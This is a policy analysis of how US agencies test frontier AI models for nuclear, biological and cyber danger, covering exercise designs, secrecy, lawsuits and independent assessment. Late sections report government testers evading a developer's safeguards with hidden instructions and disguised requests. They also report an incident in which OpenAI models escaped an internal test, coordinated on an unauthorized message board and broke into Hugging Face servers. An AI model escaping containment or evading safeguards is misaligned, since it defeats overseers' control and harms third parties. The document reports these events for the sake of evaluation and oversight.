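In NSPM-11, Trump gave intelligence, defence and energy leaders 120 days, until early October 2026, to start joint exchanges of AI data and models "accessible across multiple enclaves" (protected parts of a network). The exchanges are for using AI in national-security missions, but they might also help with joint exercises, because testers in different agencies could use them to get the same model. If Congress pays for the AI test range planned under NSPM-11, and several agencies share it from the beginning, it would be a better place for joint exercises than a weapons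 laboratory's busiest supercomputer.

### Different versions of the model

If each agency uses the copy it already has, the exercise may test three different models. NNSA's copy could be several months older than the NSA's. The copy a developer gave the Commerce center may have no safeguards, while a biologist might be using the public version. A plan could then fail at the biological step only because the public version refused to answer.

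A model's tools matter as much as its version. Claude did well on PNNL's water plant partly because the researchers had written software for it to use. The same model in an ordinary chat window would have looked much less capable.

The organizers should choose one version of the model and one set of tools before the exercise and use them at every step. They could then repeat a failed step with the safeguards off, or with another tool, to find out what stopped the model. They would need the developer's help to set this up, and they would have to accept that a newer model might be released before they finished.

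### No agreed owner of the result

No one in particular is responsible for a finding from a joint exercise, but someone has to decide whether the whole plan was dangerous, report the finding to the developer and check that the developer has dealt with it.

According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software weaknesses, confirm them and decide which to fix first. Players in a joint exercise who found a flaw in a plant's software might be able to report it there. But the clearinghouse cannot repair a biological or nuclear weakness, and fixing the software might not stop an attacker who could reach the next step another way.

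The Commerce center is the obvious body to run joint exercises because it already chairs TRAINS and has agreements with five developers, but it would depend on other agencies for nearly all the secret knowledge. Hersman argues for a new center, partly because she thinks existing bodies lack the legal authority, classified systems and cross-cleared staff to share threat information with companies. Her proposed center would conduct classified evaluations of frontier models and give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

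Hersman is right that improvising these arrangements during a crisis is a bad idea. But the first exercise may not have to wait for a new institution, since a few agencies could agree in writing on one official to receive all the results. A new center would probably make more sense after two or three exercises had shown what it needed to do.

### Findings that become more secret when combined

US classification rules let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. A joint exercise is designed to produce such combinations. Players could start with public information and end with a plan that a reviewer considers secret.

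If an unclassified exercise produced classified information, people without clearances would already know it, and it would already be on the developer's servers. The organizers would need to agree beforehand on who can stop the exercise, where the transcripts go and what the players must sign. In a classified exercise, the information would at least be in a secure place, but its classification could still be higher than that place was approved to handle. A plan based on Secret information might need Top Secret handling, and the players might then not be cleared to read their own report.

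A complete plan is also more dangerous than a list of answers if it leaks, and in biology it could look like offensive weapons work. Both are good reasons to use harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous steps and to stop the scenario early, once the organizers have learned what they need.

### Whether developers would take part

Export-control and nonproliferation laws restrict the sharing of information that could help spread weapons. Hersman points out that a developer that passes on such a finding could face civil or criminal penalties, so saying nothing may be safer. Companies that pool information could also violate antitrust law. She suggests legal protection for companies that act in good faith and a rule against using what they share to punish them.

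The second of these may be more important after the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. But a complete ban on acting would go too far, because the government might learn of an urgent danger that the company refused to fix. A reasonable compromise would give the company a fixed time to respond, except in emergencies.

Agencies also need an exception to work with a company that the administration distrusts. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies with national-security systems to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies. He let them grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include test and evaluation arrangements. A company in a dispute with the administration could therefore still take part in a joint exercise, but an agency head would have to report the exception to the White House in writing.

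The exercise would be much less useful without developers. Governments lack companies' data on suspicious users, as an essay in Time points out, so a developer could tell the organizers which strange requests real users have made.

### How many accesses three designs would need

Clearing people is probably the easiest of these costs to count. Take an exercise with 12 people:

- three nuclear specialists
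- three biologists
- three cyber specialists
- two controllers, who run the scenario
- one engineer from the company

An "access" is one person's permission to see one field's classified information, so someone allowed to see all three fields has three accesses. The example is simplified, since a real exercise could involve several compartments in each field.

| Design | Calculation | Accesses needed |
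|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 12 people × 3 fields | 36 |
| Specialists work apart and only the controllers see everything | 9 specialists × 1, plus 2 controllers × 3, plus 1 for the engineer | 16 |
| Play is unclassified and three cleared judges score it | 3 judges × 1 | 3 |

The judges in the third design do not play, so they are either three extra people or specialists who leave the game.

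The practical difference between the designs is even greater, because people who already work in a field usually have the access it requires. Suppose each of the nine specialists has access to their own field, and each controller has access to one field. The organizers would then need 25 new accesses for the first design and 5 for the second. They would need none for the third if they chose judges who were already cleared.

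One refusal or long delay can hold up everyone. If each new access had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the first design would have all its people ready on time in only 28% of cases (0.95 to the power of 25), and the second in 77% (0.95 to the power of 5). The failures would actually be related, because someone whom one agency turns down will often have trouble with another, but each additional approval would still add to the risk of delay.

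#### Everyone sees everything

This design is the most likely to find a dangerous combination. Each of the nine specialists can talk freely to the six from other fields, so there are 27 pairs who might notice one. A biologist who hears what the cyber team has obtained can say at once that it makes a biological step easier. The engineer can watch the model fail and suggest a better way to use it.

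The players' expertise could also make the results misleading, because with nine government specialists in the room, it may be hard to tell whether the model or a player connected two steps. The organizers would need a record of who suggested what, and ideally a second group working without the model.

A joint exercise would also create a security risk, because twelve people would finish it knowing secrets from three fields and a plan that connects them. The need-to-know rule exists largely to prevent this, and an agency might reasonably refuse to take part for that reason alone.

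#### Specialists work apart

In the second design, each team works on its own steps, and the controllers pass on only what the next team needs. This design can detect dangerous help within each field, and dangerous combinations across fields if the controllers recognize them. The engineer can see what went wrong in one field but not in the others.

A joint exercise in which two controllers pass information between specialists in three fields will miss combinations that only a specialist would notice. The specialists can't talk directly to those in other fields, and the controllers may not be experts in any of the three. Suppose the cyber team obtains a detail that looks unimportant to the controllers but would be valuable to a biologist. The biologist never sees it, and the plan appears to fail.

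The controllers could reduce this risk by passing on more detail than seems necessary, but each addition makes the design more like the first one. Choosing controllers who have worked in two of the fields would help more, although there are probably few such people.

#### Unclassified play with cleared judges

In the third design, players without access to classified information use a model outside any classified system. They can use the newest public version, with web access and all its tools, and discuss everything with one another and with the company. Afterwards, cleared judges read the transcript in a secure place and decide whether the plan would work.

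This design most closely matches the position of a real attacker, who also lacks access to government secrets. It can reveal a plan that is dangerous because public information fits together in an unexpected way, which is the kind of danger GAO found. The company can keep the transcript, so its engineers can reproduce the whole conversation.

The main weakness of this kind of exercise is that it misses dangers players cannot find without knowing what to ask. A judge may see that one more question would have drawn a serious answer from the model, but cannot ask it on a public system. The judge also cannot tell the players to continue in the same direction, because that would reveal that they were close. A poor result may therefore mean only that the players stopped too early.

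The judges would also have trouble combining their findings, because none could read all three secret verdicts if each had access to only one field. Giving one judge access to all three fields would fix this and raise the total number of accesses from three to five. The two extra accesses seem well worth granting, because without them the exercise would produce three separate reports, much like the separate tests it was supposed to improve on.

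Using only one judge per field is also risky because experts can disagree widely about the same model, as Anthropic's three chemistry experts did. A second judge in each field would bring the total to eight, still half the number in the second design.

Judging a plan as a whole makes it harder for anyone to work out a secret from the result. A single pass-or-fail verdict has two possible outcomes, while separate pass-or-fail marks for three steps have eight.

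### What one exercise can establish

None of these designs can measure uplift well. Even a study of individuals needs about 20 people in each group to detect a large effect, and in a joint exercise each team counts as one participant. Twenty teams with a model and twenty without, each with nine specialists, would need 360 specialists. No agency is likely to find that many, and certainly not with the right accesses.

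A single exercise can show that a dangerous combination exists, but not how often people would find it. If a team finds nothing, that does not show the model is safe. Exercises are most useful for finding leads for automated tests. For example, if the model connected two steps well, a test could use a harmless version of that connection.

AI agents could also replace some players. An agent can repeat a scenario hundreds of times with small changes, inside a classified system if necessary, without breaks or a personnel clearance. It would be a weak substitute for people in judging whether a plan is realistic, but it could show the specialists which of many possible routes are worth examining.

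### Whether to use a classified laboratory

It is reasonable to argue against running joint exercises yet. The Commerce center is small, cleared testers are scarce, and no public directive puts any agency in charge of classified biological tests. An agency that has not properly tested a current model in one field might be better off doing that first. Some of the worst biological scenarios also would not require breaking into anything.

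That argument rules out large exercises but is less convincing against small ones. Frontier models are general-purpose products, and GAO's staff needed only hours to get complete plans from four of them. Testing them only one subject at a time misses their ability to combine subjects, which is one of their main strengths. A small unclassified exercise would also take few people away from the separate tests.

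The sensible first step is a tabletop exercise, in which officials and company staff talk through what they would do with a bad result. It requires neither a model nor secret information. Hersman recommends a series of these exercises to explore how information would move between government and companies, both in ordinary work and in a crisis. They could also reveal, before the agencies have a real joint finding, whether anyone knows who would own it.

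The next exercise should be unclassified, with cleared judges, including at least one who can see all three fields. This format is the quickest to arrange and tests the product that the public uses. The organizers should keep the transcripts private, use stand-ins for the most dangerous steps and have a reviewer ready to stop the exercise. They should also run the same scenario with a team that has the internet but not the model. One comparison proves little, but it reduces the risk of crediting the model with something the players would have found anyway.

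A classified laboratory is the better venue when classified information would change the questions as well as the grading. Judges who need that information only to grade a finished plan can do so after an unclassified exercise. But if players must know where the real difficulty lies to test the model, they have to work where they can discuss it. Players are likely to need this knowledge for nuclear weapon design and for scenarios based on intelligence about what a particular foreign program lacks. They are less likely to need it for plans that depend on public science and ordinary hacking.

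Even then, a classified exercise is only worth running if the agencies can first give all the players the same recent version of the model and realistic tools. Enough players must be able to see work outside their own fields, because an exercise in which nobody can compare findings loses the openness of the unclassified design and gains little in return. One official must have the authority to receive the full result and take it to the developer, where someone must be cleared to hear it.

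The laboratories do not appear to meet these conditions for three fields at present, but they could probably meet them for two. An exercise on nuclear and cyber risks would need six specialists, two controllers and an engineer. If all nine saw everything, they would need 18 accesses, only 10 of them new under the same assumptions as before. Livermore would be a natural place to try it, because it already has both weapons specialists and a power-system testbed. Biology could be added later, once the agencies had decided who was responsible for classified testing in that field.

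## Secrecy and who can check the results

Outsiders can check the Los Alamos biology study, because its researchers published what happened to all ten participants, but not NNSA's tests of Claude or any classified testing by the Commerce center. The table shows what is public about each.

| | NNSA's tests of Claude | Los Alamos study with OpenAI | Commerce center's classified tests |
|---|---|---|---|
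| Method | Only in outline | Yes | No |
| Number of people | No | Yes, ten participants | No |
| Threshold for concern | No | The study had none | No |
| Results | No | Yes, for each participant | No |
| Changes that followed | In part: the nuclear classifier | None announced | No |

Outsiders do not even know whether the center has finished a classified test, and classification is only part of the reason. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, so the center could also keep its unclassified results private.

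### What a reassuring statement is worth

If a company announces that a classified government test of its new model raised no serious concerns, readers can reasonably conclude that the test took place and that the testers did not report a danger the company considered serious. The announcement has some value because the testers know things the company does not, and the company would take a large legal risk by inventing the result.

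The statement does not tell readers how likely the test was to find a danger. Suppose that before the test there was a 20% chance that the model could give dangerous help, and that a harmless model always passes. The value of a pass then depends on how often the test catches a dangerous model:

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
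| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

The announcement is very reassuring if the test is good, but readers learn almost nothing new from it if the test is poor. No classified test has a public detection rate.

Readers also need to know which version of the model the government tested, whether it still had its safeguards, and what the company means by "serious". When a company exaggerates, someone with direct knowledge is usually free to contradict it. Here, an official who thought the announcement was too positive could not easily explain why in public, because the explanation would be classified.

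A company could also announce its good results and withhold the bad ones. Anthropic avoids this problem by not publishing any of NNSA's results, so its silence about a particular model doesn't indicate whether the results were good or bad.

### The withheld framework for cyber testing

The clearest dispute about secrecy concerns hacking, not nuclear or biological weapons. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for companies. The benchmarks and the threshold for deciding which models are covered are classified, but the order does not classify the framework. On August 3, 2026, the White House said it had finished the framework but declined to describe it. An official said the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework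 behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day the White House showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in it.

Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. During the government's review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials, rather than a single agency, take part. At the meeting, officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release, which would solve one of the problems with earlier tests.

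These rules sound sensible, and none of them seems likely to help a hacker. The parts that did not leak may be more sensitive.

#### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and sued all four on September 1.

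Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the legal basis, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the rules for deciding who gets early access to a model. The group said it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. On the same day, it filed *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) to make the agencies answer quickly, since developers release new models every few weeks or months.

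The group calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Its complaint about secrecy is well supported, but its complaint about legal authority is weaker. The government does not need a special law to examine a model that a company offers voluntarily, though it would need one to punish a company for refusing. Only people who have read the framework can tell whether it includes any penalty.

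Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote to Trump on September 9 with 27 other organizations, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but argued that it had to disclose the standards, requirements and structure, partly because sharing the document only with the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage.

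For a while the government seemed to be cooperating. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that it had produced 132 pages of records by mid-September, though Marcus added that the framework was only "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. But on October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found in response to the narrower request, as The Information reported in early November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

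Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list of what it is withholding:

| Record | Pages | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and privileges for internal government discussions |
| A draft executive order from May, offered as the record on legal authority | 7 | The same privileges |
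| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The national-security exemption applies only to information the government has properly classified. In August an official referred to the framework as unclassified. He may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. Its rules have long allowed it to do so even after someone has requested a document. If the framework was already classified when the administration showed it to staff from several companies, all of those staff should have had clearances.

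Courts also generally do not let an agency use the privileges for internal discussions to withhold its final, working rules. The president's communications have stronger protection, but in 2013 a judge in the same court ordered the government to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely. If the framework turns out not to be properly classified, Protect Democracy has a decent case. The government has a stronger case for withholding the trusted partners' names, because it says it took them from companies' confidential customer lists.

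Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these reasons by November 6.

Even a successful lawsuit would be a slow way to check a test. The backlog of information requests reached a record in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. Protect Democracy had to sue before it got its refusal, which took 84 days.

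### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep a test's questions secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but acknowledges that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the questions were public, a developer could also keep its model's score below a danger threshold by training it to fail them, while leaving it just as able to answer others.

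Keeping the cyber threshold secret from the public does not fully prevent developers from gaming the test, because the government may share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The companies with the most to gain from a low score could therefore know the threshold, while outsiders who might notice the gaming would not.

For nuclear tests, the answer key is Restricted Data, and the limits on telling a developer which answers were right are even stricter for the public. Publishing a bad result can also do harm if the model is already on the market, because a would-be attacker learns which product to use.

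These arguments justify withholding the questions, the correct answers, and any dangerous result that nobody has fixed. They don't justify withholding everything else. If NNSA announced that six specialists had spent three weeks on a near-final version of a model without safeguards, a foreign spy would learn very little about weapon design. But a reader would learn a lot about how seriously to take the result. NNSA could publish the following for each test:

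- the version of the model and the dates of the test
- whether the model had its safeguards, and what tools it could use
- how many people took part and for how long
- whether anyone outside the testing team reviewed the method
- whether the developer changed anything afterwards

The government might object that staffing figures reveal how much it can test at once. The objection is fair for a busy intelligence agency, which could give ranges instead of exact numbers.

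#### What carries over from cyber to nuclear and biological tests

The dispute over the framework shows that officials can withhold a test's procedure without clearly establishing that it is secret. It also shows an imbalance in access, since only large companies have read the rules. Both problems could arise in any field.

Many cyber secrets go out of date. Once everyone has repaired a software flaw, a test based on it can usually be published without much risk. Information about how a nuclear bomb works stays dangerous, so NNSA cannot promise to publish its transcripts in a year or two. A court would also be much less likely to question the secrecy of Restricted Data.

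Biology is closer to cyber in this respect, because an official has to decide that a result needs protection and should be able to say why.

### One agency as standard-setter and judge

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the classified cyber standard, and its director then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under this arrangement, no expert outside the process can catch a mistake in the standard.

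This slightly overstates the NSA's power, since the agency shares responsibility for the benchmark and its director must consult other officials. But the main point is sound. An agency that has spent months building a benchmark is not the best judge of whether the benchmark is good.

The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint some of its federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These centers are private or university-run organizations that work for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. The federation suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses that works on communications and computing. The assessors would examine models, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

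The federation's model is FedRAMP, the program through which independent assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them. Cloud companies normally hire their own assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. The research centers would not have this problem because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on AI developers for money. The centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so the federation considers the extra cost and time manageable.

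The proposal would make assessors independent of the companies but not of the government. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, praised such centers because their long-term partnership with a sponsor "ensures alignment with government priorities". That is a drawback when the assessor's job is to find fault with the sponsor's work. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on the federation's list, so that center would be checking the judgement of the agency that pays for it.

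An assessor could still catch honest errors, such as a test that fails because someone set up the software badly. The assessor would be less useful if the NSA had a strong interest in a particular result. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the assessments separately and having the assessors report to Congress as well as to the agencies.

The same criticism applies more strongly to testing models for nuclear risks, where NNSA supplies the knowledge, designs the test and judges the answers. Appointing a research center would not add much by itself, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are already such centers, sponsored by NNSA. But Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapon designs. NNSA could do something similar here by having one laboratory test a model and the other repeat part of the test without seeing the first result. Both would still answer to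 NNSA, but their rivalry would give each a reason to look for the other's mistakes.

### Laboratories that use the models they test

The national laboratories are also customers of the companies whose models they might have to criticize. By the time Los Alamos published its biology study with OpenAI, it was running the company's o3 on Venado for weapons research.

There is no sign that this conflict influenced the study. If anything, the laboratory's summary overstated how clearly the model helped novices, while someone trying to please OpenAI would probably have played that help down. The conflict would matter more in a secret test that nobody could check, especially if a bad result might make the laboratory lose a tool its scientists relied on.

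The Genesis Mission could deepen this dependence. DOE is building its AI platform with universities and private companies. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* describes plans to use AI to search old weapons-test data, help run experiments, and speed up the handover from weapon designers to the factories. As DOE builds more of this work on commercial models, it will become more awkward for NNSA to report that one of them is dangerous.

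Laboratories can also have the opposite incentive, because one that specializes in testing AI for danger will get funding more easily if it finds some.

The NSA's position is even more difficult because part of its work is breaking into foreign computer systems, so it would also like to use models that are dangerously good at hacking. It wants access to all AI models, and the early-access period could give it a month's head start. According to Axios, the framework is supposed to contain rules on how the government may use a model during that time. But those seven pages are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model it is reviewing in its own operations. This is one of the best arguments for publishing them.

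Officials might also be biased against a company, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Protect Democracy argues that undisclosed rules make it impossible to tell whether favouritism affects who gets early access. A company disadvantaged by a secret threshold would have trouble proving that officials had treated a rival more leniently.

Agencies could at least disclose their contracts with each developer and keep the people who test a model separate from those who buy or use it. Choosing a laboratory with no dealings with the developer would be better, but there may not be one, because Livermore had made Claude available across the laboratory and OpenAI's agreement was with the national laboratories in general.

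### Official oversight

Members of Congress do not need a clearance to receive classified information, although their staff do. The committees that oversee NNSA and control its budget can ask for a secret briefing on its AI tests, and they can issue a subpoena if the agency refuses. But they do not automatically receive a report. The annual report that Biden ordered on nuclear tests was meant only for the president. Hickok points out that the cyber order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress either. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, Congress had not seen the cyber framework by September.

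Hickok also complains that the order gives GAO no role. The omission matters less than it seems, because GAO already has a general legal right to examine federal agencies. It has audited NNSA for years and employs people with the necessary clearances. Its access to intelligence agencies is weaker, since the president can prevent it from suing for records about foreign intelligence. GAO would therefore probably find it easier to examine NNSA's nuclear tests than the NSA's cyber tests.

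The Energy Department's inspector general can also investigate NNSA from inside the department and publish an unclassified summary. Inspectors general are supposed to be independent, but Trump dismissed the department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A successor might hesitate to pursue an embarrassing investigation into a program the president cares about.

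None of these bodies appears to have published a review of how the government tests models for nuclear or biological danger. The closest is GAO's covert testing of four chatbots in 2026, which evaluated the companies' products rather than the agencies' tests. It did show that GAO can design its own AI red-teaming and report on it publicly without including an attack plan.

Cleared scientists from outside the government could do the most technical part of a review. NNSA has used them before on a more sensitive question. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, reviewed the weapons laboratories' secret estimates of how long the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons would last. The full review was classified, but the government released a short summary with JASON's conclusion that most types should last at least 100 years. Readers could not check the calculations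 themselves, but they knew that qualified people from outside the laboratories had checked them and reached a definite conclusion.

In a similar review of AI testing, reviewers could check whether NNSA had the right version of the model, whether the agency's questions would have exposed dangerous knowledge, and whether the developer acted on the findings. A two-page public summary every year would answer most doubts about the nuclear tests. No reviewer should consult for an AI company, though this may rule out quite a few of the best candidates.

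### Testing that outsiders can see

Government testers can say more when the subject is less secret. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), Anthropic described how the Commerce center and Britain's AI Security Institute had attacked the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic said it gave the testers several versions of each system, from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and live scores from its filters. It also said it was in touch with the testers every day at important stages.

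The testers got past early filters with hidden instructions and disguised requests. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually, but after one particularly effective attack it restructured its safeguards, because a small fix would have left similar attacks possible.

Anthropic has described what kind of problem the testers found and what changed as a result, which is much more than anyone has published about NNSA's tests. But Anthropic chose the examples, and it did not say how many attacks succeeded, how long the repairs took, or whether the testers knew of weaknesses that remained. An account of the same work written by the testers would be more convincing.

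The Commerce center may have become less free to publish reports on the models it assesses. Hickok reported in June 2026 that the administration had asked the center to stop issuing them. The center still released a chemistry benchmark with Scale AI in October, but that benchmark was a product of Scale's research agreement rather than an official verdict on one company's model.

Protect Democracy contrasts the government's silence with the response to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published their own analysis based on roughly 1,300 transcripts. They reported that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board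 and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The comparison is not entirely fair to NNSA, which could never publish 1,300 transcripts about weapon design, but it shows that a company can let outsiders investigate an embarrassing failure and publish what they find.

#### Assessors inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, some outside assessors have worked inside the companies. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and it compared them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI brought in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November and described the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The table compares the assessors' publication rights with NNSA's practice.

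| Tester | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
| The four organizations at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed for each | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
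| NNSA | Models that Anthropic supplies | Neither side publishes results |

A company that can redact "confidential information" may define it broadly, and a delay of a few months could make a report irrelevant to the model's release. METR has the strongest terms, but the value of limiting redactions to "narrow" ones depends on who settles disputes about what counts as narrow.

The comparison with bank examiners is also a little generous, because METR has less power. A bank examiner works for the government and can legally demand records, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. But METR has more freedom to speak, since examiners normally have to keep their reports on individual banks secret.

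Embedded assessors can't judge whether an answer about weapon design is correct, and a clearance for METR's staff would put their findings under the same secrecy rules as NNSA's. But assessors could check the company's side of a classified test without learning any nuclear secrets. They could compare the model version sent to NNSA with the public release, check how quickly the company responded to a warning, and compare NNSA's unclassified summary with what the company told its customers. Neither company has announced that its assessors will do this. Anthropic would be the obvious place to start, because METR could at least find out whether anyone at NNSA has tested the company's latest models.
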